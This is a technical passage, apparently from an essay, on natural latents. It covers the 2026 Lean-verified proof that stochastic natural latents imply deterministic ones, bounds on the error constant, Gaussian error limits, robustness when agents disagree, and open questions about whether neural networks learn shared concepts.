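min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

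The hard cases are observables that are neither nearly independent nor nearly identical. Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) uses numerical searches to compare the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many distributions. For two binary variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. A long search over variables with three values each found ratios of about 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that occurred because the optimiser got stuck.

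The noisy bit from the first section reaches this worst ratio when X1 and X2 disagree 11 percent of the time. At that noise level, the constant and the copy each have an error of half a bit. A stochastic latent can do better. If the two bits agree, it takes their common value 95 percent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its mediation error is about 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

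Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof for binary variables that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They found a formula for a candidate for the best stochastic latent and showed that no small change improves it, but did not rule out that a larger change could.

They planned to prove the general case by showing that no stochastic latent could have a total error much below the minimum above. A reader's counterexample shows that this is false. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so the best stochastic error is zero. Yet I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits. Constants and copies don't work in such cases, so a general proof had to use deterministic latents that keep only part of each observable.

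### The proof of August 2026

A note at the head of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* records that Wentworth and Lorell never managed to repair the original argument. The new one, which Lorell released on 11 August 2026, is a different proof of a stronger statement. Let X1 and X2 be any two observables with finitely many values. Then there is a function of them, Γ, such that for every latent Λ,

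I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

The constant C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values the observables have. The same Γ satisfies the bound for every Λ, however noisy. If each of Λ's errors is at most ε, the right-hand side is at most 3Cε.

Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He did not publish a prose version and had not found a simple account of why the proof works. The proof shows that a suitable Γ exists but does not give a practical way to construct it. One of the later, sharper versions relies on maximal correlation, which is the strongest correlation possible between a function of X1 and a function of X2.

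A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement if the definitions contain a mistake. Several people read the definitions and found them correct. One of them had also written the conjecture in Lean independently, without AI and before Lorell's release. A short piece of code connected Lorell's proof to that version, and it passed a checker designed to catch cheating.

The first value of C was 1,771. Other contributors, also working with language models, reduced it to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson combined several people's work into a Lean proof that C can be less than 7. Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a bound that depends on the number of observables.

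The size of C matters because a constant latent already achieves a total error of I(X1;X2), and the theorem improves on this only when C times the stochastic error is smaller. Carol's two batches of flips share about 3.9 bits, and the bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit. Even with C = 7, the theorem guarantees only a total error of at most 7 bits, which is worse than a constant latent achieves. Sorting the flips into bins achieves 1.25 bits.

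Lorell's experiments had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.84, close to Gillen and Harwood's figure, but the real value is higher. Contributors found distributions that require constants above 1.94 and 1.96, and a computer proof based on 30 points around a circle showed that the constant must exceed 2. Olson proved that a factor of 2 is enough for the binary case.

The bridge lets Alice start from a noisy latent. If its three errors add up to s, she can replace it with a latent Γ whose errors add up to at most Cs. If Bob's latent ΛB mediates with error ε_med, the central theorem then gives H(Γ|ΛB) ≤ ε_med + Cs, though it doesn't guarantee the same bound for her original latent.

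### Why the errors have to be added together

One contributor wanted a tidier theorem in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and only its redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample that uses the same kind of dilution as the failed proof.

In the noisy bit example with its original 1 percent noise, I(X1;X2) is 0.955 bits and H(X1|X2) is 0.045 bits. Suppose Λ equals X1 with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise. When Λ is blank, the mutual information between the observables is unchanged, so the mediation error falls by only one percent, to 0.945 bits. The redundancy error is one percent of H(X1|X2), or 0.00045 bits.

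A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.955 bits, which is slightly too high, so Γ has to distinguish between at least two of the four possible pairs of values. If the pairs are arranged in a two-by-two table, any such Γ separates the two cells in at least two of the table's four rows and columns. Each separation adds half of 0.045 bits to the redundancy error, because someone who knows only that row's or column's value can't be sure which of the two cells is the true one. The smallest possible error for Γ is therefore 0.045 bits, a hundred times the error for Λ. If Λ reports X1 one time in a million, the ratio is a million, so no constant factor can bound it.

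Stochastic latents have this advantage because they can randomly mix other latents. If one latent has low mediation error and another has low redundancy error, a coin toss can decide which one to report. The mixture's errors are the averages of theirs, weighted by the coin's bias, so adjusting the bias gives every compromise between the two. Deterministic latents can't be mixed this way, and the values of finite observables can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so only finitely many compromises are available.

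The counterexample works only if Γ must mediate exactly as well as Λ. If Γ may have η bits more mediation error than Λ, a constant becomes acceptable once Λ's chance of reporting X1 is small enough, and the ratio in this family of examples never exceeds I(X1;X2)/η. The example also doesn't rule out a version in which Γ's mediation error may be a fixed multiple of Λ's. Adding the errors together avoids the problem. The diluted latent has a total error of about 0.946 bits, and the constant's is 0.955, only one percent more.

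## How far do the guarantees reach?

The translation theorem is useful only if Alice can find a latent with small errors and Bob's predictions match hers. Both conditions are hard to meet, because noise in the observables limits how small the errors can be, and a slight disagreement about probabilities can leave Alice and Bob with very different natural latents.

### How small can the errors be?

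For any latent and any distribution, the stochastic errors satisfy an exact identity:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. To prove it, start with what X1 adds about Λ for someone who already knows X2. This is what the pair reveals minus what X2 reveals alone:

I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X2).

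Then consider how much X1 and Λ together reveal about X2. We can count X1 first or Λ first, and the totals must agree:

I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

If we solve this for I(Λ;X2|X1) and add the first equation, the I(Λ;X2) terms cancel, leaving the identity. A latent therefore has redundancy errors to the extent that it carries more information than the observables share, or leaves some of that shared information unexplained.

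Information theorists studied the two extreme cases in the 1970s. Gács and Körner asked how much information two people can both extract with certainty if one sees only X1 and the other only X2. In the block example from the first section, the answer is one bit, the block label. A latent with no redundancy error can't carry more information about the observables than this amount, called the Gács–Körner common information. By the identity, its mediation error is therefore at least I(X1;X2) minus the common information. For the bit with 1 percent noise, the common information is zero, so the mediation error is the full 0.955 bits.

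The Wyner common information is the least information a latent can carry about the observables while mediating exactly between them. It is never less than I(X1;X2), and the difference is the smallest possible sum of the redundancy errors for an exact mediator. For the noisy bit, the Wyner common information is about 0.995 bits, so an exact mediator's redundancy errors must total at least 0.040 bits. Taking Λ = X1 gives 0.045 bits, which is close to the minimum. An exact natural latent exists only when the Gács–Körner information, the mutual information and the Wyner information are all equal.

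Most distributions have no simple formula for these quantities, but Gaussian variables do. A series of posts from mid-2026, whose *Introduction* describes Gaussians as the "spherical cows of probability theory", uses this to find the exact limits. Let X1 and X2 be Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ. They share −½ log₂(1−ρ²) bits. The simplest exact mediator is a standard normal variable W, with

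X1 = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) N1 and X2 = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) N2,

where N1 and N2 are independent standard normal noise. W carries ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) bits about the pair. Subtracting the shared information leaves log₂(1+ρ), so each redundancy error is

½ log₂(1+ρ).

This rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1. It drops to zero only at ρ = 1, where the two variables are identical and either one can serve as the latent. The limit is half a bit because, when ρ is close to 1, X1 and X2 are two equally good measurements of W. Using two measurements instead of one halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance of a Gaussian reduces its entropy by half a bit, however small the variance already was.

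Alice can do better by accepting some mediation error. Suppose her latent leaves a correlation of r between X1 and X2. The mediation error is then −½ log₂(1−r²), and a 2021 result by Sula and Gastpar implies that the smallest possible redundancy error per variable is ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1+r)). The two errors are equal when r = ρ/(1+ρ). Each is then ½ log₂((1+ρ)²/(1+2ρ)), which approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or about a fifth of a bit, as ρ approaches 1. All the amounts below are in bits.

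| Correlation ρ | Shared information | Each redundancy error, with exact mediation | Each error at the best balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9999 | 6.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

As the correlation increases, the errors level off while the shared information grows without limit. Strongly correlated variables therefore have natural latents whose errors are small relative to the shared information, but weakly correlated variables don't. If we add the three errors, as in Lorell's 2026 theorem, the formulas above imply that no latent has a smaller total error than a constant one when the correlation is one half or less.

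The bias of Carol's coin has about the same half-bit redundancy error as the Gaussian case, because a second batch of flips doubles the sample and again halves the variance of the estimate. The error is 0.42 bits for batches of ten flips and very close to half a bit for batches of a thousand. Longer batches don't reduce the error, but they increase the shared information, which reaches 8.9 bits for batches of a million. A die whose six faces all have unknown probabilities has five independent numbers to estimate, so its error approaches two and a half bits.

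The *Introduction* concedes that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian. The identity still holds, and an exact mediator must still have redundancy errors whenever the Wyner information exceeds the mutual information. But for most real systems, nobody knows how large that difference is.

### When Alice and Bob disagree slightly

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. A reader of the 2025 paper pointed out how useful a version that allowed small differences would be. If it held, and an AI were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its concepts for that part would have to map onto theirs. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove such a result, with the mismatch between the latents bounded by the KL divergence between the agents' predictions, but their post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To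 Tiny Mixtures* (2024) rules it out.

Suppose a channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and puts out a million bits, X2. Alice is almost certain that X2 is a copy of X1, while Bob is almost certain that X2 is random and independent of X1. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The outcomes Alice expects are about 2⁵⁰ times less likely according to Bob, and vice versa, so the KL divergence is about 50 bits in either direction.

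Alice can use X1 as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X1 determines it exactly. X2 fails to determine it only if Bob's theory is right. In that case a million bits are uncertain, so the average uncertainty is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 10⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁹ bits. Bob can use a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. Both are excellent natural latents, but Alice's contains a million bits about the channel and Bob's contains none.

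Longer channels make this worse. With an n-bit channel and a probability of 1/n² for the other theory, the errors shrink roughly as 1/n. The KL divergence grows only as 2 log₂ n, while the gap between the latents is n bits.

Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. One gave the example of neuroscientists with two rival theories of the brain who read a short paper with decisive evidence for one of them. Those few bits of information should reorganise their concepts. Another reader expected sudden changes at phase transitions, but would be more comfortable if they were rare. Alice and Bob's disagreement is also larger than it looks next to a million bits. If the channel always works the same way, a single message would show both of them which theory is right.

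Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that KL divergence might be the wrong way to measure closeness, since the two distributions are intuitively very different. They were reluctant to abandon it because they hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which uses the same quantities. A reader suggested comparing distributions by the actions they recommend, arguing that a world model's purpose is to help an agent control the world, but no one in the discussion turned this into a theorem.

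The most useful reply was that realistic agents would keep the two theories separate, with a latent for each, instead of looking for one latent for the whole mixture. In this example, we can build a latent that keeps them separate by letting Λ equal the message if X1 = X2 and be blank otherwise. Λ mediates almost perfectly for both agents, and either end of the channel alone leaves uncertain only whether the message was copied. Each redundancy error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits for both Alice and Bob, much smaller than the errors of their original latents. Alice and Bob could therefore share a concept, but the natural latent conditions don't require them to choose it.

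Wentworth and Lorell later proved that a latent that is natural for a mixture of distributions is also natural for each distribution in the mixture, provided that small changes in the mixture's weights leave the latent's errors unchanged to first order. The error for each distribution is at most the error for the mixture divided by that distribution's weight.

### Resampling every observable

Another way to choose between natural latents is to have both agents construct theirs the same way. For each observable, they draw a new value from its distribution given all the others, then use the full set of new values as the latent. If X1, X2 and X3 are three batches of 500 rolls of a die, they get the new X1 by estimating the die's bias from the other two batches and simulating 500 rolls. This resampling keeps the information the observables share and removes the noise specific to each one.

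For three or more observables, Wentworth and Lorell proved that this latent is "competitively optimal", meaning that if any strongly redundant natural latent exists with errors ε_med and ε_red, the resampled latent's redundancy error is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, and its mediation error is also bounded. They also tested the resampled latent on the 24 noisy measurements of θ from the second section. It had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits for a single measurement, compared with 2.139 for θ, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits.

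In July 2024 they added a bound for agents who disagree to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Let P be Alice's distribution and Q be Bob's. The chain rule splits D(P‖Q) into a part for all the observables except Xi and a part for Xi given the rest. The second part is exactly how much the two agents' recipes for resampling Xi differ, so it can't exceed D(P‖Q). Adding up over n observables gives a total difference of at most

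n D(P‖Q).

For the million-bit channel, the bound is about 100 bits. It applies to how Alice and Bob would generate the latent from the same data, but their latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell called the bound "mediocre" because of the factor of n.

This argument uses only the chain rule, so it does not depend on the resampling lemma that Gillen and Harwood refuted in 2025, and neither does the optimality theorem for three or more observables. But Gillen and Harwood's counterexample rules out a two-observable version of that theorem with constant factors. In the faulty machine example, resampling both observables produces the same second alarm as before, and that alarm's redundancy error can exceed the original errors by any factor.

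Wentworth and Lorell also have a version of the theory that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, and they consider it more robust to disagreement. A reader objected that it still requires both agents to have observed the same data.

### Do good latents exist, and would anyone find them?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Wentworth's earlier theorems in 2023. Soares shared the hope that humans and machines would converge on the same abstractions, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", mainly because a central theorem worked only for infinitely many variables. An abstraction such as "window" has to work in a world with finitely many windows, and Soares couldn't derive a finite version from the theorem or get one from Wentworth. Soares thought a repair was plausible and wanted to see one.

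That complaint, which resembles the one Chan, Lang and Jenner made, does not apply to the framework that Wentworth and Lorell published later that year. Another of Soares's doubts applies more readily. He thought the "magic step" in a related theorem was the assumption that a small summary exists. The natural latent theorems likewise describe what follows if a good latent exists.

Wentworth and Lorell agree that an approximate natural latent does not always exist. They suggest looking for systems with widely separated timescales, where some features of the state almost never change over a given period while everything else is thoroughly scrambled. The lasting features are an approximate natural latent between the state at the start of that period and the state at the end. This covers the gas and perhaps many solid objects, but it is harder to say what it implies for a concept like "friend".

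There may also be too many latents. Robert Adragna considers a collection of dogs. What all the dogs have in common is a natural latent, but so is what the three-legged grey ones have in common, and every other subset has its own candidate. The theory doesn't predict which of these an AI would learn.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski reviewed in *Condensation* (2025), handles overlapping groups by allowing a separate latent for each subset of the observables. For example, if data points form four clusters arranged in two groups, there are latents for what each group shares and what each cluster shares, and each point keeps its own noise. A model's score on a set of observables is the sum of the conditional entropies of all the latents that contribute to that set. The score can't be less than the entropy of the observables, and a perfect condensation reaches this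 minimum for every set. If two models are perfect, each latent in one is a function of the latents in the other that contribute to at least the same observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) derives the agreement theorem for exact natural latents as a special case. It also converts an approximate natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, in a condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one observable together form a weakly redundant natural latent. Strong redundancy also requires that almost nothing is shared by only some of the observables. Condensation works well only when small amounts of data nearly determine the latents, so noise limits it too.

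Even an exact natural latent may be too hard to find. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, points out that neural networks learn through small local improvements and so struggle with patterns that are useless until every piece is in place. The standard example is parity, which is whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose two long strings are random except that their secret parities always match. The parity is an exact natural latent, but a network trained in the usual way would be very unlikely to discover it. A network that missed it would predict that the strings are independent. The theorem gives Alice no guarantee about such a network, because it applies only when both sides make the same predictions about the observables.

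Other commenters doubt that the theory covers the concepts that matter most. One argues that "love" and "humor" may depend on the architecture of human minds, so an AI with a different architecture would have less reason to learn them. Another thinks the work slightly improves our understanding of "extremely toy cases". *The Plan* describes natural latents as a foothold and now focuses mainly on finding the next one. It lists several things natural latents don't explain, including how a mind should represent the shared information and what laws relate one high-level variable to another. It calls the question of how neural networks represent the structure of their environment "much more wide open".

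No published experiment appears to have measured mediation and redundancy errors in a trained neural network. The available evidence covers only how similar networks' representations are overall. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same geometric pattern. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. A high score is therefore poor evidence of shared concepts. A low score is also weak evidence against natural latents, because two networks could both represent the temperature of a gas while differing in everything else.

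A direct test would split the input into two parts, such as two camera views of a room, and estimate the three errors for a variable inside the network. In the Gaussian series, when two views share many independent features, the best latent for a given mediation error reduces all the strong correlations to the same level and leaves weaker ones unchanged. The test could therefore check the prediction that, as the views overlap less, a shared concept should lose its features one at a time instead of gradually blurring.
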